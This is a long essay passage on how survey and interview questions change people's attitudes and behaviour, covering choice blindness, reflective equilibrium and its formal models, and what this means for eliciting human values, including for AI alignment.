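The last row of the table is the most worrying. The six preregistered trials, with 59,053 participants in total, showed no effect, while the other 37 showed an average effect of 0.09. Researchers who preregister a trial publish their plan before they collect any data, which makes it harder to leave an unwelcome result unpublished. Miles and colleagues still consider the effect genuine, partly because it remained at 0.07 in the trials with the soundest methods, but they accept that selective publication could have produced it.

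The preregistered trials do not quite settle the matter, because the control groups in some of them received a reminder. Two thirds of the participants came from a single British trial on bowel cancer screening, in which everyone got a letter announcing the test and half also got a questionnaire about such things as disgust and how much they would regret not taking it. Another of the six trials added questions to an invitation for a health check. These trials measured the effect of adding questions to a reminder, which may well be smaller than the effect of questions on someone who has not thought about the subject for years. The added effect is still the relevant one for a health service hoping to improve attendance, since it would already be sending the reminder. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as Wood and colleagues' review, judged the case for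 using questions in public health to be limited.

Wood and colleagues also found that the effect was larger on average in laboratories (0.38) than outside them (0.17), and among students (0.31) than among other people (0.12). Easy behaviours changed more than difficult ones. Asking people to predict their conduct had a larger effect (0.29) than asking about their intentions (0.12, not clearly different from zero). The effect shrank as the time between the question and the behaviour grew, although some experiments found changes months later. In one, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent. In another, cited in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18 per cent after a year.

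Researchers disagree about whether questions can also encourage bad habits. Patti Williams, Lauren Block and Gavan Fitzsimons reported in 2006 that students took illegal drugs more often after answering a question about whether they intended to. Other researchers reanalysed the data and raised doubts. Fitzsimons, Block and Williams (2007) replied with further replications and repeated their warning. Wood and colleagues' pooled figure for risky or undesirable conduct was −0.05, which doesn't support a general increase but is consistent with some people doing more and others less.

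### Why a question might change conduct

A common explanation is that asking about an attitude makes it more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind faster. A man who likes vegetables but seldom thinks about them might choose them at the canteen because a survey on healthy eating has reminded him that he likes them. If this is right, the same survey should make someone who dislikes vegetables even less likely to choose them, which would explain the households that lost interest in buying after repeated questions. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2013), in *Why does asking questions change health behaviours?*, tested the idea on 151 university staff and students. Those who had reported their intentions to eat healthily showed more accessible attitudes towards healthy food on a reaction-time test, and accessibility helped to explain which snack they chose. But Miles and colleagues scored this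 experiment 12 out of 14 for risk of bias, where 14 is the worst. Accessibility also fades, so it does not easily explain a change in behaviour a year later.

Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. A woman who is asked whether she will give blood remembers that she ought to and that she never has. She can ease the discomfort by giving blood. When an experimenter first let people affirm their own worth, which is known to reduce dissonance, the question had less effect. But in another experiment, people with a strong preference for consistency, who should feel dissonance most, did not respond more strongly to the question.

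Making a prediction may also commit people to it. Someone who has told a caller that she will vote might feel that staying at home would break her word. If the commitment were to the caller, a live conversation should have more influence than a form, but in Wood and colleagues' data the average effects were almost the same, 0.22 with personal contact and 0.24 without. People could still feel committed to their picture of themselves. Sherman suggested instead that people write a mental script of the action while predicting it, then follow the script when the occasion arises. Jonathan Levav and Fitzsimons added that people may mistake the ease of imagining an action for a sign that they are likely to do it.

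Wood and colleagues tried to compare these explanations by rating every study on factors such as how uncomfortable its participants would have felt about breaking their prediction. None of the explanations was well supported. Accessibility was related to the size of the effect but explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation, dissonance was unrelated to it, and actions that were easier to imagine had smaller effects, the opposite of what Levav and Fitzsimons would expect. Because outside raters supplied these scores long after the studies were run, the results are weak evidence against any one mechanism. They do mean that nobody can yet predict from theory which questions will change behaviour.

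*When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) found that people who suspected an attempt to influence them adjusted their behaviour to resist it, if they had enough attention to spare. This partly explains why questions about anticipated regret, which can sound like a lecture, had an average effect of only 0.08.

### Questions about imagined cases

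All these experiments asked people about their own future. In *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001) tested whether hypothetical questions, which nobody has to take as true, are harmless.

In one of their experiments, they asked participants how their consumption of cakes and pastries would change if strong scientific evidence had shown these foods to be much less unhealthy than people think. Participants then chose a snack, and those who had considered the question were more likely to choose cake over fruit. Another experiment imitated a push poll, a call that spreads a damaging story in the form of a survey question. Before the 2000 Republican primary in South Carolina, for instance, callers asked voters whether they would support John McCain if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child.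 In the experiment, a hypothetical question of this type reduced the share of participants who voted for the candidate it mentioned, according to Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011). Fitzsimons, Hutchinson and colleagues stressed in a later review, *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice* (2002), that respondents had clearly known the question was hypothetical.

The effect grew when people thought harder about the question, mainly when the supposition was relevant to the decision they then had to make. This is awkward for tailcalled, because the extra thought went into material the questioner had chosen. In interviews afterwards, some participants seemed unaware that the question had influenced them, and Fitzsimons and Shiv concluded that people would find the influence hard to counteract. The interviews are weak evidence that the process is unconscious, since people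 can be aware of an idea and still misjudge how much it swayed them.

The original pair and two colleagues returned to the subject in *Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Moore, Neal and colleagues, 2012). They first showed that a hypothetical question makes the particular good or bad knowledge it refers to more accessible. In five more studies they varied things that should strengthen or weaken this effect. Questions had more influence when they fitted what people already believed, for example that politicians are corrupt, and less when people knew that such questions can sway them. In one study, real prospective jurors filled in a questionnaire like those courts use to select juries. It told everyone not to draw conclusions about the case from the questions. Some jurors were asked how learning that the defendant belonged to a gang would affect their impartiality. On paper, those jurors still gave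 more guilty verdicts and harsher sentences than the others.

A simpler reading of some of these results is that people inferred facts from the question. Lawyers do not usually ask about gangs at random, so a juror may reasonably infer that this defendant has something to do with one. The question would then have changed her beliefs about the facts but not her values about crime. The same goes for the candidate and perhaps for the cake. Armstrong's question about Neanderthals offers no such hint, because nobody would assume the interviewer knows where the tribe lives. So we cannot assume that effects would be as large for questions about values, where the interviewer has no facts to reveal. The same researchers also did both the original work and the follow-up, and no independent group appears to have published a direct repetition of the 2001 experiments. The voting effect shrank when other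 researchers studied it, which is a reason for some caution about these results too.

### Liking what one has chosen

Elicitation often asks for a choice instead of a prediction, and choosing may itself change what a person likes. In a classic experiment that Jack Brehm reported in 1956, 225 women rated household products such as a toaster and a desk lamp, and each then chose one of two she had rated to keep. When the women rated everything again, they rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had given up lower, particularly if their first ratings of the two had been close. Brehm explained this by dissonance. Having turned down a good lamp is uncomfortable, and a woman can ease the discomfort by deciding that the lamp was worse than she had thought.

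For half a century, researchers used this design to show that choices change preferences. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could spread apart even if nobody's preferences had changed, because ratings are noisy and a choice is further evidence about what the person liked all along.

Suppose 100 women rate both the toaster and the lamp 5 out of 10, but these ratings are slightly off. Half of the women actually like the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4, and the other half like the lamp at 6 and the toaster at 4. Each woman takes home the one she likes more. When they rate the products again, the errors average out, so the chosen products average 6 and the rejected ones 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 points, although every woman likes both products as much as before. Even if only 80 of the women take the product they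 like more, the chosen products average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 and the rejected ones 4.4, a gap of 1.2.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing. A choice cannot influence ratings made before it, so any spread between the first and second ratings in this group has to come from noise and from what the choice reveals. They still found one. In the example with imperfect choices, this control group would also show a gap of 1.2 points. If a group that chose after the first rating and before the second showed a gap of 1.7, choosing would have caused only the extra 0.5. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was too general, since the artefact vanishes or reverses under some assumptions, but they agreed that the old design could not be trusted.

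With the control in place, the effect shrank but did not disappear. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), a meta-analysis by Maya Enisman and colleagues, pooled 43 studies that dealt with the artefact in some way. The average effect across about 2,200 participants was 0.40 standard deviations, larger than any effect in the table above.

In the neatest of the controlled studies, people's choices could not reflect an earlier preference. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to pick the one they would prefer. What flashed up was actually meaningless. The experimenters then told participants which destination they had "chosen", and participants rated it more highly than before, but not when a computer had made the selection. Sharot and other colleagues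 later contacted participants from a similar experiment, in which people had really chosen between holidays, and found that the changes had lasted two and a half to three years. Moti Salti and colleagues (2014), who used Chen and Risen's control, found a change only for pairs where people remembered their choice. If that holds in general, choices among hundreds of similar items should have little lasting effect, because people will forget most of them.

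### Defending an answer one did not give

Remembering a choice may matter so much because people treat the memory as evidence of what they like. If so, a false memory should have the same effect as a true one. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced a method that made it possible to test this, though they were first interested in whether people notice when someone switches their answer. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked for the reasons for the choice. People spotted only 13 per cent of these swaps as they happened. The rest of the time they gave reasons for choosing the face they had turned down, sometimes praising a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had picked lacked. Johansson and Hall call this choice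 blindness.

The blindness may be less complete than the figure suggests, since a polite participant can notice something odd and not mention it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites pupil measurements which suggest that some participants who report nothing have registered the swap at some level. This matters for understanding how people monitor their own choices, but it makes little difference to the swap's later effects. When Johansson's team showed participants the same pairs again in a 2014 study, they more often chose the face the experimenter had given them in the swap. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here, because the participants' original choice had revealed a liking for the other face, and the artefact would therefore bias the results in the opposite direction.

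Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether moral opinions are better protected than preferences about something as trivial as strangers' faces in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They approached 160 people outdoors and asked them to mark on a clipboard how far they agreed with statements such as "the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism". When participants turned the page, a slip of paper bearing some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing versions with the opposite meaning underneath. The marks stayed in place, so someone who had agreed with surveillance now appeared to have opposed it. According to Wu, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time. About half the participants argued plainly for the opposite of their stated view at least once.

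Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, the same laboratory asked 162 voters about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. It then altered their answers to favour the other side and went through the resulting total with them. The voters corrected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of participants accepted the false total. When asked again how they would vote, 48 per cent were open to changing coalition. That figure includes people who had been undecided from the start, and it is not known how they all actually voted.

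In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues measured how long such changes last. They altered some of the answers that 140 people gave on current political issues. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Both before they left and a week later, participants in both groups rated the issues closer to the false answers than they had originally, and the shift was considerably larger in the group that had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People who did better on tests of analytical thinking caught more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

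These experiments involve a deception that no honest survey would use, so they show what can happen to an attitude, not what ordinary questions do. They also come mostly from one laboratory, which followed political attitudes in this way for at most a week. The comparison between the two groups is still informative about ordinary elicitation, because both were deceived to the same degree and differed only in whether they gave reasons. Interviewers often ask people to explain their answers. Annotators explain theirs too, and Wu found that they missed 91 per cent of swaps when judging chatbot replies.

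### Small averages and weakly held views

Questions can make almost no difference to who goes for bowel screening and yet move political attitudes for a week, partly because averages hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose a survey makes 55 people in 100 ten points more favourable to something because they already leaned that way, and makes the other 45 ten points less favourable. The average rises by only one point, although everyone has moved by ten. Most trials of the question-behaviour effect report only the average. They would also miss a change in attitude that did not lead to action. Going for a test takes more effort than ticking a different box, and in Wood and colleagues' data the effect was smaller where the behaviour was harder.

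Some of the contrast is probably not real. The large effects tend to come from small experiments by people who were looking for them, while the small effects tend to come from large trials with published plans. If somebody ran the political experiment on 20,000 people, the shift might well be smaller.

The remaining explanation is that questions mainly affect people who have no firm view. Two findings support this. In the 1993 surveys, the question about buying a computer had more effect on households that had never owned one. The women in Brehm's experiment changed their ratings most when they had first rated the two products similarly. But questions about giving blood affected experienced donors more than novices, and when Wood and colleagues sorted the experiments by people's experience with the behaviour, they found no reliable difference. The average effect was 0.26 for people with no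 experience and 0.14 for people with a great deal, though the second figure comes from only nine tests.

Experience and involvement are poor measures of how firmly someone holds a view. A regular blood donor already has a habit and a favourable attitude, and a question can prompt her to act on them without changing her values. The politically involved Swedes presumably had opinions about most issues in the news, but not necessarily firm ones about, say, the tax on petrol. Having to find arguments moved them further. Asking a person to judge an unfamiliar case and then justify her judgment is therefore more likely to change her view than the trials of postal questionnaires suggest.

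## Deciding whether the first or the later answer counts

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that a bystander is allowed to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. The interviewer takes her through more cases and asks for her reasons, and by the end she thinks he isn't. An experiment could show that the questions changed her mind, but it couldn't show which answer to use, because that depends on what the answer is for. A pollster predicting an election wants something close to the first answer, because voters won't be questioned at length before they vote. A surgeon wants the answer a patient gives after hearing the risks, and would be negligent to rely on an earlier one.

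In these two examples, the purpose determines which answer counts. The choice is harder when someone only wants to know what a person values, as Armstrong's imagined system with the violin does. Anyone who sides with tailcalled then needs a reason to think that reflection improves answers rather than merely changing them. Moral philosophers usually look for that reason in reflective equilibrium.

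### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

Nelson Goodman described the method as it applies to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and we justify the rule by showing that it leads to inferences we accept. Goodman thought this circle was harmless. If a rule leads to an inference we can't accept, we change the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule we won't change, we reject the inference.

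In a 1951 article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls proposed looking for principles that would explain the judgments of reasonable, well-informed people. He counted a judgment only if the person making it felt certain, had nothing to gain, and was not consciously applying a principle. He also excluded judgments on hypothetical cases, so he would have excluded answers to Armstrong's question about Neanderthals.

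He had dropped that restriction by 1971, when he named the method "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the outcome. She then looks for principles that explain these judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she finds less convincing on reflection, and continues until they agree.

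Rawls let people leave out judgments they make hesitantly, which would exclude many answers to questions about unfamiliar matters. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who feels a faint attraction to equality. If he leaves out that attraction because he is unsure of it, he will never learn whether a good principle supports it.

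In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgments and only smooths out irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred and Norman Daniels developed in 1979, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about such things as psychology or personal identity. Daniels required these theories to have some support of their own. Otherwise she could count a moral judgment twice, by basing a principle on it and then defending that principle with a theory derived from the same judgment.

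Supporters of the method disagree about how much the initial judgments should count. Catherine Elgin holds that a person needs a reason to abandon one. Michael DePaul allows for something like a religious conversion, after which the person keeps hardly any of them.

### A change of mind about the trolley

Judith Jarvis Thomson, one of the philosophers who made the trolley problem famous, long believed that a bystander may divert the trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one workman. An imagined case changed her mind. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she gave the bystander a third option, diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill him instead. Thomson argued that morality does not require him to choose this, but that if he is unwilling to give up his own life for the five, he cannot decently make the workman give up his. In the original case, the bystander cannot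 sacrifice himself, but she concluded that this does not give him a right to sacrifice the workman, so he must let the five die.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses four sentences from a reconstruction of this argument by Tanja Rechnitzer. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to save five hostages.
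2. The bystander may divert the trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

A woman might start by accepting the first three sentences. The fourth would explain her judgments about the judge and the man on the bridge, but it contradicts what she thinks about diverting the trolley. At first she assumes that diverting a threat is somehow different from creating one. Then she hears Thomson's case, can no longer see why that difference should matter, and replaces the second sentence with its opposite.

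Under reflective equilibrium, her change of mind is progress. One principle now explains all her judgments, whereas before she treated similar cases differently and couldn't say why. The principle also lets her judge cases she has never considered. She could instead have kept the second sentence and rejected the fourth, as many philosophers do, since the method only rules out keeping both.

### The method as a formula

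"Explains" and "agree" are vague words, and critics have doubted that anyone could make the method precise. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote it as a set of rules that a computer can follow. A person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model fixes in advance which sentences imply which others. It rates the person's position on three qualities, each with a maximum of 1:

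Account = 1 − (d/n)²
Systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²
Faithfulness = 1 − (e/n)²

Here n is the number of issues, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. To get d, count 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication of the theory on which the person has no view. Systematicity is high when few principles, p, have many consequences, q (which include the principles themselves). Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives, and e is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments on other issues cost nothing. The overall score is

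Z = a × Account + s × Systematicity + f × Faithfulness

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1.

The person first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts whichever theory gives the highest score. She then keeps that theory and adopts whichever commitments give the highest score. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. The process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many positions.

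With the weights Freivogel used (0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), the formulas give these scores for the trolley example.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 to 3, each treated as a principle | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Sentences 1 to 3, with sentence 4 as the theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Accepts sentence 4 but still approves of diverting | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
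| Accepts sentence 4 and condemns diverting | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The woman adopts the fourth sentence as her theory because it is much simpler than a list of separate verdicts, and then reverses her judgment about diverting. The last two rows differ in only two columns. Condemning the diversion raises account by one sixteenth and lowers faithfulness by one sixteenth, so she reverses her judgment only if account has the larger weight. If faithfulness had the larger weight, she would accept the principle and still approve of the diversion, despite the contradiction.

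The weight on faithfulness expresses how much the original data count. If it is 1, no commitment ever changes, which is roughly Armstrong's position once someone has given a first reaction. Tailcalled would set it much lower. Beisbart and colleagues don't say what the weight should be, but they mention that one could fix it for the whole method, let it vary with the topic, or leave it to the person reflecting. They advise against setting it at zero because initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and because someone who abandons them all may have changed the subject.

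When an issue is completely new to a person, the weight hardly matters, since they have no initial commitment to be faithful to. Armstrong and tailcalled should therefore disagree least about one-step hypotheticals and most about repeated questions on issues the person already had a view on.

### Where different starting points lead

Reflection doesn't always lead to the same place, so where people start and the order in which they consider things can matter. In one example that Beisbart and colleagues constructed, a person accepts five sentences that are consistent but unconnected. One principle would explain three of them and contradict a fourth, while a rival principle would do the same for a different three. The two principles contradict each other, and the best positions built on them score equally well. Which position the person ends up with depends on chance, although her starting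 point and her weights are the same each time.

Freivogel tested how common this is with 26,000 randomly generated starting points, each involving seven sentences. He focused on runs that ended in a full equilibrium, where no position scores higher and the commitments exactly match what the theory implies. About half the starting points could lead to a full equilibrium. For 77 per cent of these, every run from the same starting point ended in the same one. For the rest, the outcome depended on how ties were broken. He also compared pairs of people with different starting points, each of whom could reach only one full equilibrium, and found that 27 per cent of the pairs reached the same one.

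They did move closer together. At the start, 7 per cent of pairs had compatible commitments, meaning that one person could accept both sets without contradiction, but 31 per cent of the pairs of end positions were compatible. In a separate simulation, Freivogel tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of implications. Typically, about 870 starting points led to just 22 end positions, which is evidence against the criticism that the method could justify anything. Yet for every sentence in every set, some starting points led to accepting it and others to accepting its negation.

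Most of this narrowing seems to come from systematicity, the preference for simple theories. With faithfulness at 0.10, raising the weight on systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 and then 0.55 reduced the typical number of end positions from 32 to 22 and then 16. With systematicity at 0.20, raising faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.25 made almost no difference. The weight on account also changed in these comparisons, so they don't isolate the effect of either weight, but Freivogel also attributes the narrowing to systematicity. This is a mixed result for anyone trying to learn people's values, because people may agree because they both like tidy principles, even if they didn't value the same things to begin with.

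Other simulations are less encouraging. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but found that a community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of the original model. They drew no general conclusion about which performs best because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

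The outcome of real reflection probably depends more on the path taken than these figures suggest. The simulated people survey every possible theory at each step, so only ties can send them in different directions. A real person considers the cases she happens to meet, or those an interviewer chooses for her.

### The case for each answer

Armstrong's argument for the first answer is about power, because a questioner has had the least opportunity to shape it. First answers are also easier to compare. If a town asks 1,000 residents the same question about a tram line, they all answer under similar conditions. If it then gives 100 of them a weekend of lectures and discussion, their new opinions may be wiser, but they no longer represent the opinions of the residents who stayed at home. A council that acts on them is following the opinion it thinks the town would hold after similar discussion,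 rather than the opinion the town holds.

Neither argument shows that the first answer is accurate. The experiments with prices and noises showed that a first answer can depend heavily on details of the question that nobody intended to matter. Asking everyone the same question makes the answers comparable but may distort them all in the same direction. The first answer is therefore most useful for describing a population, or when there is reason to distrust whoever chooses the questions.

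People who prefer later answers say that they are better informed and more coherent. Being better informed is much the stronger reason. A patient who learns that an operation will cost her the use of a hand may change her answer without changing her values, and hardly anyone would hold her to what she said before. Coherence is less reliable, because people can achieve it by making their answers fit an arbitrary starting point. The people who had been asked about 50 cents, for example, gave orderly prices afterwards. Someone who wants to use a later answer should therefore find out what the person has learned since the first one, and be suspicious of the change if they have learned nothing.

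There is also a case for counting both answers. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew discusses whether to adopt a child when becoming a parent may change how much one values being a parent. He proposes that someone in this position treat their earlier and later selves as a group, each with its own values, and decide on the group's behalf. This seems right when both answers express something the person really cared about at the time. It works badly when one of them was a slip or a guess, because that answer doesn't reflect what either self valued. Someone must also decide how much each self counts, which is much the same problem as choosing the weight on faithfulness.

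A researcher can also avoid the choice by keeping only what stays the same across answers. In the noise experiment, for example, she could report the students' steady ranking of annoyances and say that they had no settled price. She would learn less than she had hoped, but she would not have to justify choosing one arbitrary answer over another.

### Objections to reflective equilibrium

Many critics think the method only makes a person's prejudices consistent. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think a person's confident judgments are credible, and making them consistent does not help if they were wrong to begin with. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone whose considered judgment is that we ought to kill people at random. The usual rules let him start from that judgment if he is calm, informed and confident.

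In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that it is better to examine such judgments during the process, when the person can compare them with everything else she believes, than to screen them out beforehand. T. M. Scanlon adds that we need not regard someone's conclusions as justified just because he followed the method conscientiously. We can go back over his reasoning and ask where ours differs and whether he chose better there. These replies work well for a philosopher with years to think and colleagues to argue with, but they help much less with somebody answering a 20-minute questionnaire, whose later answers will at best approach a narrow equilibrium.

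The order of the cases can also affect the result, even among professional philosophers. Rawls conceded that the course of reflection might influence which principles a person settles on. Defenders reply that the psychology of order effects is itself a background theory, so a careful person will learn about it and compensate. But she can't see the cases afresh in a different order. An interviewer can give the cases to different people in different orders and check whether their conclusions differ.

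Others object that coherence is too easy to achieve, and the formal model illustrates this. If faithfulness has no weight, a person can get a perfect score by believing that the judge may frame the innocent woman, believing whatever follows from that, and having no opinion about anything else. That single principle implies all of the person's commitments and nothing more, so account and systematicity are both 1. Any other single principle does equally well, whatever the person thought before. Restoring a weight of only 0.10 is enough to separate the positions. For the woman who started with the first three sentences, condoning the judge then scores 0.944, compared with 0.994 for condemning the diversion.

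Baumberger and Brun hold in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that equilibrium requires more than coherence. A person's initial commitments give her reason to keep her views as they are, even when the goals of inquiry favor revising them. This is an important concession, since they want answers to improve. It means they cannot simply discard the first answer once they have a better one, because without the first, the later answer would be just a neat set of opinions and not an answer about this person's values.

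Finally, Peter Singer and Raz suspect that the method is empty, because its defenders respond to each new criticism by adding it to the list of things to reflect on. Scanlon thinks this criticism is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds, because the method still does not allow anyone to declare a class of judgments justified or worthless in advance. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reviewed the main objections and concluded that one version seems able to withstand them if it aims at the kind of justification that goes with understanding a subject. Even if they are right, a questionnaire designer would still have to decide which cases to present and when to stop.

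### What people would want if they knew more

One might try to predict what people would conclude on reflection, instead of making them reflect. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a powerful AI system. The system would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

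In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box B has done what Fred wants, though not what he asked for. Predicting what a person would want is harder when it involves her values, and Yudkowsky named several possible problems. Her extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, which he called spread, or contradict one another, which he called muddle. They may also be so far from what she thinks now that she could not understand them. He wanted the system to act only where the wishes of different people largely agreed, and to give objections more weight than approval.

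This procedure leaves a good deal undetermined, although it seems to avoid measurement effects because nobody has to answer a series of questions. A person who "knew more" would have learned the facts in some order, and the order might matter, as it does with the trolley cases. There is no proof that someone who went on thinking would reach a stable view, and she might keep returning to views she had already abandoned. It is also unclear how far to extrapolate, since a little more thought and a thousand years of it might give opposite answers. Finding out who people wish they were also means asking what they wish now. Their replies would be first answers too, and many people would be making up their minds as they spoke.

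*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* advises against hoping for universal agreement, and suggests that people who train AI systems use reflective equilibrium to give the systems a more coherent version of the trainers' own morality. Its worked example gives little reason to expect this process to settle. Someone thinking about the trolley problem first defends the rule against using people as a means, then suspects that the rule merely rationalises an evolved instinct. They go on to suspect the same of the wish to save the greater number, cite brain scans in favour of saving the greater number after all, and then wonder why reason should be more trustworthy than emotion. A system predicting this person's considered view would get a different answer depending on which argument it stopped at.

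### When a change is legitimate

Even without an end point to aim at, one can still ask whether a particular change came about in an acceptable way. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, part of a series of posts on value change, distinguishes three kinds of change. A person can replace a value, as when a woman decides that animals matter and stops eating meat. A person can also develop a new value, as when a man who has always prized courage comes to prize compassion as well. Finally, a person can refine an existing value, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also excludes misleading people in other ways.

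Ammann argues that such changes are unavoidable because nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations on which they have no view. Ammann accepts that sometimes only the means change while the fundamental values stay fixed. If I want a yellow box because I think there are chocolates in it, and lose interest when I learn that it is empty, I valued the chocolates all along. But Ammann denies that every change is of this kind. Anyone can explain away any change by inventing a deeper value that stayed the same, such as pleasure, but nobody can then use that explanation to predict what the person will do.

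A reader of the series was not persuaded. He held that our real values are by definition the ones we don't want to lose, so anything we are content to see change was only ever a means. He thought people mistake one for the other because they are confused about themselves. This is a consistent way to use the word "value", but it doesn't help an interviewer much, because she can't tell from a person's answers which of their values are real in that sense.

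Asking people to give a reason for a change in their values is a weak test of whether the change is welcome, because the experiments on choice blindness show that people fluently defend answers they never gave. It is more informative to ask what would change the person's mind back. If the woman gave up diverting the trolley because of Thomson's argument, she should reconsider on hearing a good objection to it. In some cases, a change can be welcome even though the person cannot give a reason for it. Agnes Callard, whose work Ammann discusses, describes people who set out to appreciate fine cooking before they can say what is good about it. Another reader of the series observed that people absorb the values of a new group of friends all the time, and few of us would call them victims, though most could not give a reason for the change.

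A further test is whether the person later endorses the change. Someone who is glad months later that she changed has not been left with a view she rejects, but successful indoctrination also produces people who are glad of it. It therefore helps to ask her beforehand whether she is willing to have her mind changed in this way, which is a different question from whether she would accept the new view. Most people would agree to hear the other side of an argument but would refuse to spend a week with a sect without sleep. Asking beforehand has limits because, as L. A. Paul has argued, people cannot fully imagine how experiences like parenthood will change them.

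A change should also not depend on the wording or order of the questions. An interviewer can check this for a group, though not for each person in it, by varying both at random. Requiring a change to be independent of everything would rule out all genuine changes of values, which Ammann defines as changes that could have gone another way. On this definition, a change that would have occurred however the person's life had gone only unfolds something that was already in her. It is more reasonable to require independence from things the person herself considers irrelevant. She may be happy to say that meeting a refugee changed her politics, but not that the order of the questions did.

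The remaining test is whether somebody else designed the change. A change that comes from thinking about the violin alone for ten minutes passes, but one that comes from ten minutes with a salesman does not. However, somebody designs every questionnaire, and teachers and parents openly try to change people. The relevant questions seem to be whether the designer was aiming at a particular answer, whether the designer would gain from it, and whether the person was free to stop. A researcher who would be equally content with either answer about the violin, and says why she is asking, comes much closer to passing than the salesman, even if her questions change the price just as much.

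These tests concern how a change happened, not whether its result is good. The drawback is that they would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, which many people would want to press. But whoever was allowed to press it would presumably also decide what counts as peaceful.

Recording people's first answers and protecting them from change has its own risks. In a later post, Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change also wrongs people, because it deprives them of a say in who they become. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people who express a value as a number or an explicit rule attend to what it captures and gradually stop noticing what it leaves out. People in a school that measures education by grade averages may forget about curiosity, and then lose the means of discovering that the measure was incomplete.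 Ammann grants that such measures are useful for comparing and combining information. She supports her argument with examples, not measurements, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. In one example, a recruiter who reads the applications herself may realise halfway through that she is looking for patience more than brilliance, but she will have no occasion to find this out if software ranks applicants by the criteria she wrote on the first day.

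## Writing and ordering the questions

A questionnaire meant to record people's first answers should contain as few questions as possible, because any question can affect the answers that follow. If the aim is to help people think before they answer, the designer has to ask much more, and she then has to justify the choice and order of everything she shows them.

### Recording first answers

The safest design asks each person only one question on a topic. Suppose a town wants to know what residents think about ten matters, including the tram line. It picks residents at random and randomly assigns each of them one topic and one of two wordings. Nobody answers two questions about trams, so no earlier tram question can have influenced the answer. Comparing the two wordings shows how much the answers depend on phrasing. If 60 per cent support "a tram line" and 45 per cent support "a tram line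 paid for by local taxes", the town should report both figures, because the extra words are accurate, as "handmade" was for the violin.

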